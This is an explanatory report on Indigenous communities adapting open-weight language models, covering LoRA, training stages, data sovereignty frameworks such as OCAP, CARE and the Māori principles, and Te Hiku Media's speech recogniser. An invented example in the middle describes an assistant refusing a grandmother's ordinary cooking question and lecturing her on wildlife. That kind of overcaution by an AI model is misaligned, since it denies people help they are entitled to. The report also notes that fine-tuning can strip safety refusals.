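# Community-controlled fine-tuning and whose values an adapted open model holds

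## What does it mean for a community to adapt an open model?

Community-controlled fine-tuning means taking a language model that another organisation has built and released, and training it further on a community's own material. The community decides on the data, the release and the intended behaviour. Much of this work concerns Indigenous languages. *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?* (Tanner and Kerry, 2025) reports that at least 40 percent of the world's 6,700 languages are endangered, and that few of those have much digital text. Researchers call a language with little digital text "low-resource". The term describes nothing else about the language, and some communities reject it.

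A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and train it further to change its behavior.

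### Open weights

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, while many companies keep theirs private and sell access through a website or a programming interface. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. The definition does not include training data. Most developers hold back their data and training code, and for this reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, separates open-weight models from open-source ones. Meta's Llama models are open-weight rather than open-source because they come with restrictive licence conditions and no training code.

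The upstream model is the released model that a community starts from, the upstream developer is the organisation that made it, and an adapted model is the result of further training. Because the community can run everything on its own machines, it never has to send sensitive recordings to a company's server. Nobody can recall published weights, which protects the community if the company changes its mind but also means that the community can't take back an adapted model it publishes and later regrets. The *International AI Safety Report* adds two drawbacks. The access that permits adaptation also makes safeguards easy to remove, and flaws in the upstream model pass to everything built on it, where the upstream developer can't push a repair.

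### What each stage of training changes

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, which makes the sequence unusually easy to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage called pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in nearly six trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text, and its weights are adjusted slightly in response to its errors. The model picks up grammar, facts and attitudes from this text. A shorter stage called midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The resulting pretrained model continues text but has no settled habit of answering, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

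Instruction tuning gives the model that habit. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model trained on about 2.27 million of these pairs. The next stage, preference tuning, uses a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The result is the instruction-tuned version, which most people use as a chatbot.

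Safety training is the part of this process that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid abusive or biased output. Only about 90,000 of those 2.27 million examples, or 4 percent, were safety prompts. Their answers came from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese company's model. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out fine-tuning data that showed signs of Chinese political values, among other things. So two organisations had already shaped how Olmo 3 declines a request before any community could download it.

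Safety training is also not confined to one stage. The larger reasoning model scored 64.8 on the team's safety tests after supervised fine-tuning and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. A later version with a longer run of reinforcement learning scored 83.6, although the prompts for that stage covered mathematics, code, instruction-following and general chat, with no category for safety. People adapting the model therefore probably can't preserve its safety training by leaving a single stage alone.

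A community adapting an open model usually does continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, or both in turn. Continued pretraining trains the model further on next-word prediction, using plain text such as stories, transcripts or old newspapers. It mainly changes how well the model handles the community's language. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the community's own prompts and answers, which changes how it responds. Few archives contain such prompts and answers, so somebody usually has to write them.

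Either form can update every weight in the model, which takes a great deal of memory. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual way round this. A layer of the model stores its weights as a matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns. LoRA leaves W₀ fixed and learns a correction to it, built from two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + s·BA

Here B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and s is a scaling factor. The rank r is far smaller than m or n. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the upstream one, and training then changes only A and B. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts 131,072, under 1 percent as many. *COLA* (2025) reports that, across a whole model, LoRA can reduce the number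 of trained parameters ten-thousandfold and cut memory use to a third.

LoRA's savings come with some loss in performance, though the size of that loss is disputed. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports that LoRA often falls short of full fine-tuning but forgets less of what the model knew. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews similar evidence from instruction tuning, where models trained with LoRA stayed closer to their earlier knowledge. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Gemma model learned new facts as well through LoRA as through full continued pretraining, once the rank was high enough. That result comes from one small model answering factual questions, and a language the model has barely seen is a harder test. Forgetting less can also be a drawback for a community, because what the model retains includes its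 upstream developer's habits. The model's behaviour can still change while W₀ stays fixed, because it depends on the sum of W₀ and the LoRA update.

### Why communities adapt instead of building

Communities adapt open models rather than train their own mainly because of cost. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a report from the University of Waikato in New Zealand, compares Meta's computing resources with those of the Waikato team. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on over 15 trillion tokens of text, using 16,000 H100 chips, NVIDIA's data-centre processors. At the report's quoted price of US$25,000 to 30,000 per chip, the chips alone would cost $400 to 480 million. The Waikato team did most of its work on consumer graphics cards with 11 to 24 gigabytes of memory, which it kept on the Hamilton campus with the data. Training from scratch was impossible on these cards, but fine-tuning was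 feasible with the help of LoRA and of quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits.

Llama 3.1 405B is an extreme case, but even a much smaller model costs far more than a radio station or a tribal archive could afford. Ettinger and colleagues needed 1,024 H100s for about 56 days to produce their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which they estimate would cost $2.75 million in rented computing. Money also can't supply enough text, because no endangered language has trillions of written words. An upstream model brings general competence from other languages, so the community's smaller collection only has to redirect it.

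Some developers build from scratch anyway, which avoids the inherited weights that every adapted model has. *Pearl-Chat* (2026) presents one such model for Luganda, a language of Uganda, released under a permissive licence. It handled Luganda's grammatical agreement correctly 98.5 percent of the time, but only 48.2 percent when the developers left out the initial pretraining stage. Its perplexity on held-out text was 1.20, which means that it usually gave the correct next token a high probability. Ordinary prose is not that predictable, so the test text was probably narrow and repetitive. The project is good evidence that developers can build a small specialised system from scratch, but weak evidence that they can build a general assistant that way.

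### Control over data, model and behaviour

Researchers have often asked language communities for long hours of annotation without giving them recognition, payment or a say over the resulting models. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) calls this pattern extractive. Adapting an open model could give communities more control, but "control" can mean several things.

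Control over data is the power to decide who may collect, see and train on a community's recordings and texts, and on what terms. Control over the model is the power to decide who holds the weights, where they run, and whether anyone else may download them. LoRA makes this easier because the trained matrices form a small separate file, an adapter, which a community can keep or share apart from the upstream model. *Data Synthesis and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource NMT* (2026) describes a translation project for Q'eqchi', a Mayan language. The project's developers chose open weights and consumer hardware so that they could return the adapters to the communities to run independently. Control over behaviour is the power to decide what the model says, what it refuses, and what it treats as normal or good.

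A community can gain some influence over a model's behaviour without holding its weights. Some companies, for example, let customers fine-tune a closed model through a programming interface. A community that does this sends its data to the company, which keeps the weights.

The opposite gap is easier to miss: a community can have full control over its data and its adapted model without having chosen how the model responds. In an invented case, a tribal council records its elders, transcribes the recordings under its own consent rules and lets no outsider copy them. It downloads an instruction-tuned open-weight model, trains an adapter on a computer in its own office, and publishes nothing. Then a teenager asks the assistant, in the community's language, about a mourning ceremony that only certain families may describe. The assistant describes it at length, because the upstream developer's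 training text included an anthropologist's book from the 1930s. When her grandmother asks how to prepare a bird for the feast that follows the ceremony, the assistant refuses and adds a paragraph on protected wildlife.

A community can control an adapted model's hardware and data more directly than its behaviour. A council can lock a server room and enforce a consent form, but it cannot tell what the model will refuse by inspecting the weights. It has to question the model, and the answers cover only the questions it thought to ask.

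### Two starting points

Developers of open models often publish both a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version, and the version a community chooses to adapt determines what kind of safety problem it will have.

The instruction-tuned version can already hold a conversation and refuses some requests. Further training may weaken or remove those refusals, even when the new material is harmless, because it moves the model away from the state that instruction tuning produced. The pretrained version never had that training, so a model adapted from it will lack those refusals unless the community writes its own examples or borrows someone else's, along with whatever values those carry. If an adapted model explains how to make a weapon, it may have lost a refusal that better technique could have preserved, or it may never have had one to preserve.

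In practice, the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a model are less distinct. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data into midtraining, so their pretrained version has already seen some examples of how an assistant replies. The Waikato team reports that continued pretraining erases a model's chat ability, so the model needs chat data again. A community that continues pretraining an instruction-tuned version may therefore end up with a model closer to the pretrained version than it intended.

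Communities do not always have this choice. Alibaba, for example, released no pretrained version of Qwen 3 32B. A few developers release more than two versions. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists five published versions of the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 8B, from the pretrained model to the one that has gone through a final alignment stage, and a community could in principle start from any of them.

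### Who counts as a community

Several kinds of organisation work in this field, and they answer to different people. A tribe, such as a Māori iwi or one of the hapū (kin groups) within it, has political authority far older than any model. A language organisation has a narrower mandate. Examples include Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori radio station, and the Sámi groups Divvun and Giellatekno, where native speakers do the development and the Norwegian government funds it. A university team usually has the skills and computers but has to get its authority from somebody else. Tanner and Kerry describe how a team from IBM Research and the University of São Paulo built a writing assistant for Guarani Mbya, a language of Brazil, then paused the work pending community consensus because of fears about exposing the language online. The team made the decision to pause in response to the community's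 objection, but the community did not make that decision itself.

National programmes are the hardest to classify because they use the same vocabulary as community projects. NVIDIA, which sells AI chips, defines "sovereign AI" as a nation's capacity to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) argue that companies now sell sovereignty as a product to both governments and communities, which lets the companies define it. They also point out that since 1998, Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted rights over their data against the federal government's claims. A community may want to take back control from the state itself, so a national model is not necessarily community-controlled.

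A national programme may be able to do more to shape a model's behaviour than a small language project can. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the Swiss model, which public institutions trained from scratch on up to 4,096 processors. The team wrote a charter of eleven principles for the model's behaviour and recruited 163 Swiss residents to rate them. Among those who took a side, agreement averaged 97.3 percent. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the principles include clear writing and preventing harm, and the residents were rating a finished draft. The team used Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, to score the Swiss model's answers on controversial topics against the charter.

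In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) offers a test that applies to all of these bodies, which is whether the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. He draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In a firm the owners set the rules, and under regulation the state does. The test requires agreement on who belongs to the governing group, which is rarely obvious for a language. Fluent speakers, descendants who never learned the language and the residents of a territory are different groups and may want different things from a model.

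## What do Indigenous data sovereignty frameworks ask of a language model?

Indigenous peoples wrote rules about who may collect and use information about them long before anyone trained a chatbot on their languages. The right behind these rules is called Indigenous data sovereignty. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025) defines it as the right to own, control, access and possess data that derive from Indigenous peoples and concern their membership, knowledge, customs or territories. The paper comes from the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a group of seven independent experts who advise the UN Human Rights Council. Its definition of Indigenous data includes language, so it covers dictionaries and taped conversations as well as censuses.

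Data sovereignty usually means that data are subject to the laws of the country where they are stored. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, contrasts this with the Indigenous sense, in which data remain subject to the laws of the nation they came from. A Māori recording stored in Virginia would fall under American law in the usual sense and under Māori authority in the Indigenous one. The Expert Mechanism distinguishes sovereignty from governance. A company or university can practice governance by adopting good rules for handling Indigenous data, but only Indigenous peoples can exercise sovereignty over those data.

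### The Declaration and consent

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples on 13 September 2007, with 143 states in favour (United Nations, 2007). The Declaration does not bind states as a treaty would. It was not written with datasets in mind, and the Expert Mechanism finds a right to access and control data only by implication, in thirteen articles.

Article 31 is the closest fit for a language archive. Under it, Indigenous peoples have the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their traditional knowledge, including oral traditions, and states must take effective measures to protect that right. The National Congress of American Indians and the Native American Rights Fund (NARF) relied on this article before the Expert Mechanism in July 2026, but they were discussing genetic resources and traditional knowledge and did not mention AI.

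The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples made free, prior and informed consent a standard in international practice. Consent is free when nobody applies pressure, prior when it comes before the work starts, and informed when the people deciding understand what will happen. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples applies this standard to all data collection concerning Indigenous peoples.

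The hardest part of consent for a language model is making it informed. A speaker who recorded a word list in 1985 agreed to its use in a dictionary, and nobody could have described to her a program that would imitate her sentences. A developer today can describe the program but can't list everything it will produce. In its statement *EMRIP19* (2026), the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus argued that developers cannot obtain this consent by having people click to accept digital terms, which many in its communities may not have read or understood. Because the knowledge is collective, the Caucus wants decisions about it to follow customary law and collective procedures.

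### Canada's OCAP principles

First Nations in Canada had a working set of rules nine years before the Declaration. In 1998 the steering committee of a First Nations and Inuit health survey settled on ownership, control and access. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* credits the idea to Cathryn George of the Association of Iroquois and Allied Indians. The committee soon added possession.

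Ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information. Control extends to every stage of research, from planning to managing the results. Access is the community's right to reach information about itself, no matter who holds it. Possession is physical control, which the Centre describes as how a community can assert and protect its ownership. The committee had learned from experience why possession matters. If a ministry holds the only copy of a survey, the community's ownership of it depends on the ministry's goodwill.

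OCAP grew out of a history of outside researchers taking material and giving little back. One case the Centre cites is a 1990s diabetes study of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona, in which researchers collected blood and later used it for other work that tribal members said they had never agreed to. Language archives can also be reused without consent. For example, stories that people recorded for a school curriculum could end up in a training set twenty years later.

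OCAP belongs to First Nations, and the Centre does not offer it as a standard for all Indigenous peoples. It registered the name as a trademark in 2014 and 2015, after finding that researchers and others were distorting the principles. Each First Nation may also interpret them in its own way, so a developer can't declare a model OCAP-compliant just by checking it against the four definitions.

### CARE as an answer to FAIR

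Researchers who manage scientific data have their own set of principles, FAIR, published in 2016. Data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. A speech archive with a permanent identifier, good descriptions, a standard file format and a clear licence does well on all four. Those features also make it attractive to a company gathering training data. FAIR does not require anyone to make data public, but its principles are all about making data easier to use and don't address who benefits from that use.

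*CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) argues that principles such as FAIR promote data sharing "while ignoring power differentials and historical contexts". Its publisher, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, is an international network of Indigenous data experts. The Alliance responded with four principles about people and purposes, which it traces to a workshop in November 2018.

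Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples should gain from the data, including from any value that others use the data to create. Authority to control covers individual and collective consent and the right of peoples to decide how data represent them. Responsibility means that anyone who works with the data must show openly how the work helps, build skills in the community, and find resources for data grounded in Indigenous languages and worldviews. Ethics covers the whole life of the data. Indigenous peoples themselves judge harms and benefits, and the metadata (the descriptive record attached to a dataset) should include the data's origin, purpose and any limits on later use.

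The Global Indigenous Data Alliance presents CARE as a complement to FAIR. An archive could satisfy both by publishing a full catalogue entry for every tape while leaving access to the tapes with the community. But the Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) puts CARE first. It also calls CARE a minimum standard, extends it to data that institutions collected years ago, and gives priority to local frameworks wherever they exist. Someone assembling a model in forty languages could therefore have to follow forty sets of rules. In Sápmi, for example, the Saami Council adopted its own ownership and access principles in 2024.

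### The Māori principles

In *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), the network Te Mana Raraunga bases Māori rights in data on the inherent rights of Indigenous peoples, which it sees as recognised in the Declaration and in te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. The network organised the brief under six Māori concepts.

Under rangatiratanga (authority), Māori control Māori data from creation to reuse, and the data are stored in New Zealand whenever possible. Every dataset has a whakapapa (genealogy), so its metadata should at least record where the data came from, why and in what context they were collected, and who took part. Whanaungatanga (obligations) makes anyone who handles data accountable to the people the data come from. Under kotahitanga, Māori should benefit both individually and collectively. Manaakitanga (reciprocity) covers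 dignity and consent. Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) includes deciding which data are tapu (restricted) and which are noa (open).

Two details in the brief are useful for old archives. It requires stronger governance to compensate where consent is loosely defined, which gives archivists a way to handle tapes whose speakers signed nothing. The network also states that collective rights will prevail over individual ones "in some contexts", but doesn't list them.

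Amber Craig, a Māori technologist interviewed in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), treats information as a living taonga, or treasure, which people look after rather than own. The First Nations Information Governance Centre speaks of both stewardship and ownership, so the two traditions may not differ much. The difference could still matter for a model, because a steward has to be able to pass an adapter on, whereas an owner may sell it outright.

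### One recorded story, three kinds of right

Suppose an elder tells the story of how her clan came to its valley. Her people tell it only in winter, and only the clan may tell it. A university linguist tapes her in 1978 with her permission, and she dies in 1990. Now a developer wants the tape for an adapted model.

Privacy law protects the elder as an identifiable person, including her name, her voice and anything she revealed about her health. In the European Union, the general data protection rules stop applying to a person's data at death. Even if she were alive, the developer could delete her name and have someone else read the transcript aloud. The clan would still object, because its objection concerns the story, not whether a stranger can identify her.

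Copyright doesn't help much more. It protects a particular wording or recording for a fixed term, and it belongs to an author or to whoever made the recording, here possibly the linguist's university. The story itself has no known author and is older than any copyright term. A model that retold it in new sentences might copy nothing the law protects. *AI Reflections*, a teaching resource from the University of British Columbia, says more generally that copyright and intellectual property law make little provision for collective ownership and stewardship.

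Under a collective right, the clan decides whether a machine may tell the story at all, to whom, and at what time of year. The elder's permission still counts, since CARE recognises individual as well as collective consent, but it may not have been enough, because the story may never have been hers to release. None of these frameworks sets an expiry date, so the clan's right does not end with her death or after seventy years.

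The law has been slow to recognise a community's rights in its information. The First Nations Information Governance Centre explains that First Nations created OCAP largely because no Western law or concept recognised such rights. Some limited recognition now exists. A treaty adopted in May 2024 at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN's agency for patents and copyright, obliges states to make patent applicants disclose the source of any traditional knowledge associated with genetic resources on which their invention rests. UBC also describes Indigenous data sovereignty as part of Canadian law, through federal and provincial legislation on the Declaration. But the treaty concerns patents, and legislation that commits a government to the Declaration does not by itself give the clan a title to its story that a court would enforce against a developer.

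Collective rights can also conflict with an individual's wishes. Suppose the elder wanted everybody to hear the story because she feared it would die with her, but her clan's present leaders want it closed. The Māori principles sometimes allow the collective to prevail, and OCAP leaves the matter to each First Nation. An outside developer can't resolve the dispute from either text, because the answer depends on the clan's own law and on who may speak for the clan.

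Badly designed systems can settle such questions by accident. IT for Change, an Indian digital rights organisation, told the Expert Mechanism that India's programme to digitise land records had dispossessed Adivasi (Indigenous) communities because it failed to account for traditional collective property. A consent form with a single signature line also fails to account for collective ownership.

### From data to models

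*Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023) is the most explicit attempt to extend these data principles to software. The document, from the Māori research programme Tikanga in Technology, summarises a paper by Brown and colleagues. It keeps the six Māori headings but rewrites the text under them. The programme argues that algorithmic systems that use Māori data or are applied to Māori "should be subject to Māori rules, laws, and governance". Māori would control a system's motives, design, choice of inputs and deployment. They could challenge its outputs, and developers would have to build in a means of redress. Communities would also decide whether outputs, as well as inputs, are tapu or noa.

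The Expert Mechanism's draft study of May 2025 also extends Indigenous sovereignty to "algorithmic models and artificial intelligence systems", in a single sentence that opens a paragraph based on a submission from IT for Change. But in the formal advice annexed to the draft, the experts wrote only of sovereignty over data. They treated generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) as one of the uses of data that Indigenous governance should cover, a point that came from a presentation by the Māori demographer Tahu Kukutai. The draft therefore provides only limited UN support for extending sovereignty to models.

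In the United States, Traci Morris of the Tribal Nations Policy Institute argues for extending sovereignty beyond data, under the term "Tribal digital sovereignty". Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* reports that she distinguishes this wider idea, which covers a nation's models, code, contracts and data centres, from data sovereignty. She was speaking to investors in November 2026, and each of the 575 federally recognised tribes may take a different view.

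Alternatively, the frameworks don't need to be extended to models if model weights already count as data. Te Mana Raraunga defines Māori data as digital or digitisable information "about or from Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments". A file of weights is digital, and after training on Māori speech it is partly "from" the Māori language. The Expert Mechanism's definition is even broader because it includes information that "may affect" Indigenous peoples.

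This reading covers too much. An upstream model contains traces of thousands of peoples' texts in the same weights, and all of those peoples would have a claim on the same file. The argument is much clearer for a LoRA adapter, which needs the upstream weights to work but can be trained on one community's material alone. On this view, a community could claim its adapter under the existing data principles but would need the later extensions to make any claim over the upstream model.

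The table covers the stages of a model from the first recording to the model's withdrawal. The second column lists what the data frameworks imply, and the third lists what later writers have added.

| Stage | Follows from the data frameworks | Later extension | Who argues for the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting text or speech | Individual and collective consent before collection; a record of source, purpose and limits | Hardly any needed; collective consent also governs scraping and click-through terms | Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus |
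| Training | Consent that covers this use, including for material collected long ago | Community control of the system's motives, design and inputs | Tikanga in Technology |
| Holding the weights | Possession of the recordings and texts; possession of weights only if they count as data | Authority over models and code, and over where they sit | Tikanga in Technology; Expert Mechanism, in its draft study; Morris, as Tallgrass Institute reports |
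| Generating output | Respect for dignity; limits on access to restricted material; a share in the benefits | Community decisions on which outputs are restricted; a right to challenge outputs and obtain redress | Tikanga in Technology |
| Retiring the model | Protection against future harm; return of the data | Control over maintenance and deployment, which implies a power to switch the model off | Tikanga in Technology, by implication |

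The last row is the weakest because none of these texts has a rule for deleting weights. A community can take a tape back from an archive but not from a trained model, where the recording has changed millions of numbers that other recordings changed too. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without it. That is manageable for an adapter on a local machine, but no developer is likely to retrain an upstream model that cost millions of dollars just to remove one story. Consent before training therefore has to matter more than consent to an archive, where a family can change its mind later.

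### What the frameworks contain about a model's values

In the earlier hypothetical example, a tribal council's assistant described a restricted mourning ceremony to a teenager, then refused to tell her grandmother how to prepare a bird for the feast.

The frameworks cover the ceremony well. An anthropologist's book about the ceremony is Indigenous data because it contains information about a people, and CARE applies to material that outsiders collected long ago. Under the Māori principles, a community in this position would decide that the knowledge is tapu. The council has a strong complaint against the upstream developer, even if there is no court to hear it.

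These frameworks hardly apply to the refusal, because it came from the upstream developer's safety training, which used no Indigenous data. The council could fully comply with OCAP and CARE in its own project and still have a model that lectures the grandmother.

Some of the frameworks' wording comes close to addressing values. Under CARE, those who work with Indigenous data should support data grounded in Indigenous worldviews and should not use data that portray Indigenous peoples in terms of deficit. Te Mana Raraunga wants tikanga, meaning Māori custom and correct practice, to underpin the use of data. The assumption seems to be that a system built on the right data, by the right process, will reflect the right outlook. That is plausible for a statistical report but much less certain for an adapted model, which is trained on trillions of words from elsewhere before it is trained on a few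 thousand community documents.

Algorithmic sovereignty goes further, because control over a system's design ought to include control over what it refuses. But even this concept doesn't clearly cover every use of a language model. Tikanga in Technology defines an algorithmic system as one whose outputs people use for "decision-making or support". That plainly includes a program that screens benefit claims, but it includes a chatbot that tells children stories only if "support" is read broadly. The breadth of the other principles suggests that the drafters intended a broad reading.

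The frameworks have good reason to leave values open. The First Nations Information Governance Centre says OCAP is not a doctrine or a prescription, because each First Nation makes its own decisions. If an international body published a list of correct Indigenous values for chatbots, it would take away the authority these frameworks exist to protect. Still, the right to decide is less useful to a community that can't see which choices others have already made for it.

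Tikanga in Technology also includes a principle that developers should be open about who took part in a system, their motives and the system's inputs, and should be able to trace how they used Māori data. Most developers withhold their training data, and a community that adapts one of their models cannot meet that standard, however careful it is. Nor can it rule out that the developer scraped the community's stories without consent, which the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus says is already happening to its peoples. On a strict reading, the principles would exclude most upstream models, except the few whose developers released their data, such as Olmo 3, where a community could at least search for its own name. Communities that adapt a closed-data model are accepting the upstream developer's breach of the principles in return for a tool that works in their language. Many would think that a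 fair trade-off, but the frameworks give them no guidance on when to accept it.

### Statements on AI in 2025 and 2026

UN bodies began to address AI seriously in 2025, mostly in terms of participation. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025) addressed its recommendation on AI to the UN's own entities. *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples' rights in the age of AI*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, describes the Forum's position as support for meaningful inclusion in the development, governance and application of AI. Inclusion is a weaker demand than control, because a company can include people in discussions and still overrule them.

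The Expert Mechanism went further, advising states and companies to obtain free, prior and informed consent in their work on AI, adopt CARE where no local framework exists, and invest in Indigenous-led AI projects. It issued the final version of the study on 6 August 2025. In October, a draft resolution before the UN Human Rights Council (2025) took note of the study, which in UN usage signals neither approval nor disapproval.

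At the Permanent Forum's session in April 2026, the discussion widened to land and water. Grist, an American environmental news outlet, reports that Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, an Indigenous leader from Chad, presented a study on AI as both an opportunity and a danger. Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026) reports that AI can help communities detect fires, deforestation and illegal extraction. The experts it cites also want governments to prevent land-grabbing, water exploitation and mining connected with data centres and their energy supply. None of the data principles directly addresses these harms. Training an adapter on a few graphics cards uses little power, but the upstream model was trained in a data centre that occupies somebody's land.

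At the Expert Mechanism's panel on AI in Geneva in July 2026, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus called for companies to stop commercial use of Indigenous languages and knowledge without collective consent. It also asked for funding for technology under communities' direct control, and pointed out that many communities still have no reliable internet. It urged the Mechanism to issue specific guidance on AI. This request came a year after the Mechanism's advice on data, which suggests that the Caucus did not find that advice sufficient for AI.

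According to a United Nations transcript, a speaker for the Sámi Parliament said in Geneva that the Parliament wants a place in Norway's national AI initiative so that new language models "reflect our realities". This demand concerns what a model expresses, so proper consent for every Sámi text in the training set would not alone satisfy it.

Researchers at the United Nations University took a similar position in September. *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (Park, 2026) introduces an opinion piece in which Park and Gio Lugo Miole call for Indigenous authority over how AI systems are developed and used. They treat data sovereignty as central to that authority, so they too approach the model through its data.

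According to UBC, the Cherokee Nation convened a task force on AI, data sovereignty and cyber security in late 2024, and its report starts from Cherokee community values. The recommendations include governance committees and a questionnaire for any company that wants to work with the Nation. Paula Starr, the Nation's chief information officer, told a conference in 2025 that AI "must serve the collective good and uphold Cherokee values", and that a tool which compromises this has no place in the Nation's systems. The Nation has made values a condition of purchase, which no data framework does. The questionnaire can establish what a vendor intends, but even the vendor may not know whether the model behaves accordingly, particularly if it built its product on somebody else's weights.

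## How have language communities built and governed their own models?

A community that builds its own system doesn't have to rely on a vendor's answers to a questionnaire. Most of the projects that have got furthest work with speech, because much of what communities have kept of their languages is on tape. Someone has to transcribe a tape before anyone can search it or train a text model on it. SFU News' *FLAIR project at SFU harnesses AI to revive Indigenous languages* (2026) estimates that one hour of audio can take a proficient speaker up to 40 hours to transcribe. A speech recogniser produces a first draft much faster, which the speaker then corrects.

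### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand's far north, has the longest record. It opened in 1990 and, according to the public broadcaster RNZ, belongs collectively to five iwi: Ngāti Kuri, Te Aupōuri, Ngai Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. In 2013 the station asked the community's elders what to do with its recordings, and they wanted the stories online for their own people. The station then built its own platform because the big global ones make users sign over some rights in whatever they upload, according to Lee's article on NVIDIA's blog, *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The platform now has about 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers, some born in the late nineteenth century.

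Transcribing the archive by hand took too much time, so in 2016 the station set out to build a speech recogniser. Elders came in to read phrases aloud, but there were too few of them, so the station also appealed to children and second-language learners. In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, which gave the station more than 300 hours of speech matched to text. The station told contributors that it would look after the recordings but "you still own your audio", according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project, thought that only a Māori organisation could have done it. Tribes own the station, which made its promise easier to believe than the same promise from a software company.

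The engineers began with an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation and trained it on the new recordings. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, all of them Te Hiku staff, describe a later move to Conformer, a newer design in a version from NVIDIA. The training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the word error rate fell from 27 to 10 percent. This measure compares the machine's transcript with a correct transcript of N words and counts substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I):

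WER = (S + D + I) / N

Lee reports 92 percent accuracy for Māori and 82 percent for speech that mixes Māori and English. The station's staff built the test set used to measure the error rates, and Lee writes for the company that supplies the station's toolkit, so both have a stake in the results. But few outsiders know Māori well enough to have built a better test.

Leoni and colleagues describe a release that the station held back. An earlier version of the recogniser lost text whenever a second person started speaking in an interview. To measure the fault, the language specialists assembled an hour of radio news segments, each with a presenter and two interview clips. The engineers joined recordings of different speakers end to end to make training examples of speaker changes. The retrained model lost less text and had a lower word error rate, so it was ready for release by the usual engineering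 standard.

The language specialists then read the transcripts. Native speakers in the northern region often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", although everybody spells it with "wh". Earlier versions had handled this correctly, but the new one did so only some of the time. It turned *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", two real words that make no sense together, and had begun to confuse *ko* and *kua*, which can both open a sentence.

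The team decided that the confusion between *ko* and *kua* could wait, because a sentence with the wrong one was still grammatical. The "wh" fault blocked the release because the model no longer reliably transcribed the speech of the five tribes to which the station is accountable. The team suspected that the fault came from 930 hours of English audio it had added to the training data, in which an "h" sound is usually written "h". It rebalanced the data with about 90 hours of regional speech from the public campaign and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. This fixed the fault, and the error rate fell again.

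The average score across all words hid a failure that mattered a great deal to speakers of one dialect. Te Hiku caught it because two or three people who knew the dialect reviewed every version alongside three or four engineers and could stop a release. Many organisations consult native speakers, but far fewer let them reject a version that scores better.

Te Hiku's licence limits use of the data to purposes that benefit Māori. The public can use the recogniser through Kaituhi, an online transcription service, and, since 2026, through Te Hiku Media's dictation app, *Piki*, which runs entirely on the user's device. The station still depends on others for money and tools. It trains on eight NVIDIA processors, and a government science fund has paid for its main language programme, Papa Reo. That seven-year grant began in 2020 and is close to its end.

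### Fine-tuning chat models at the University of Waikato

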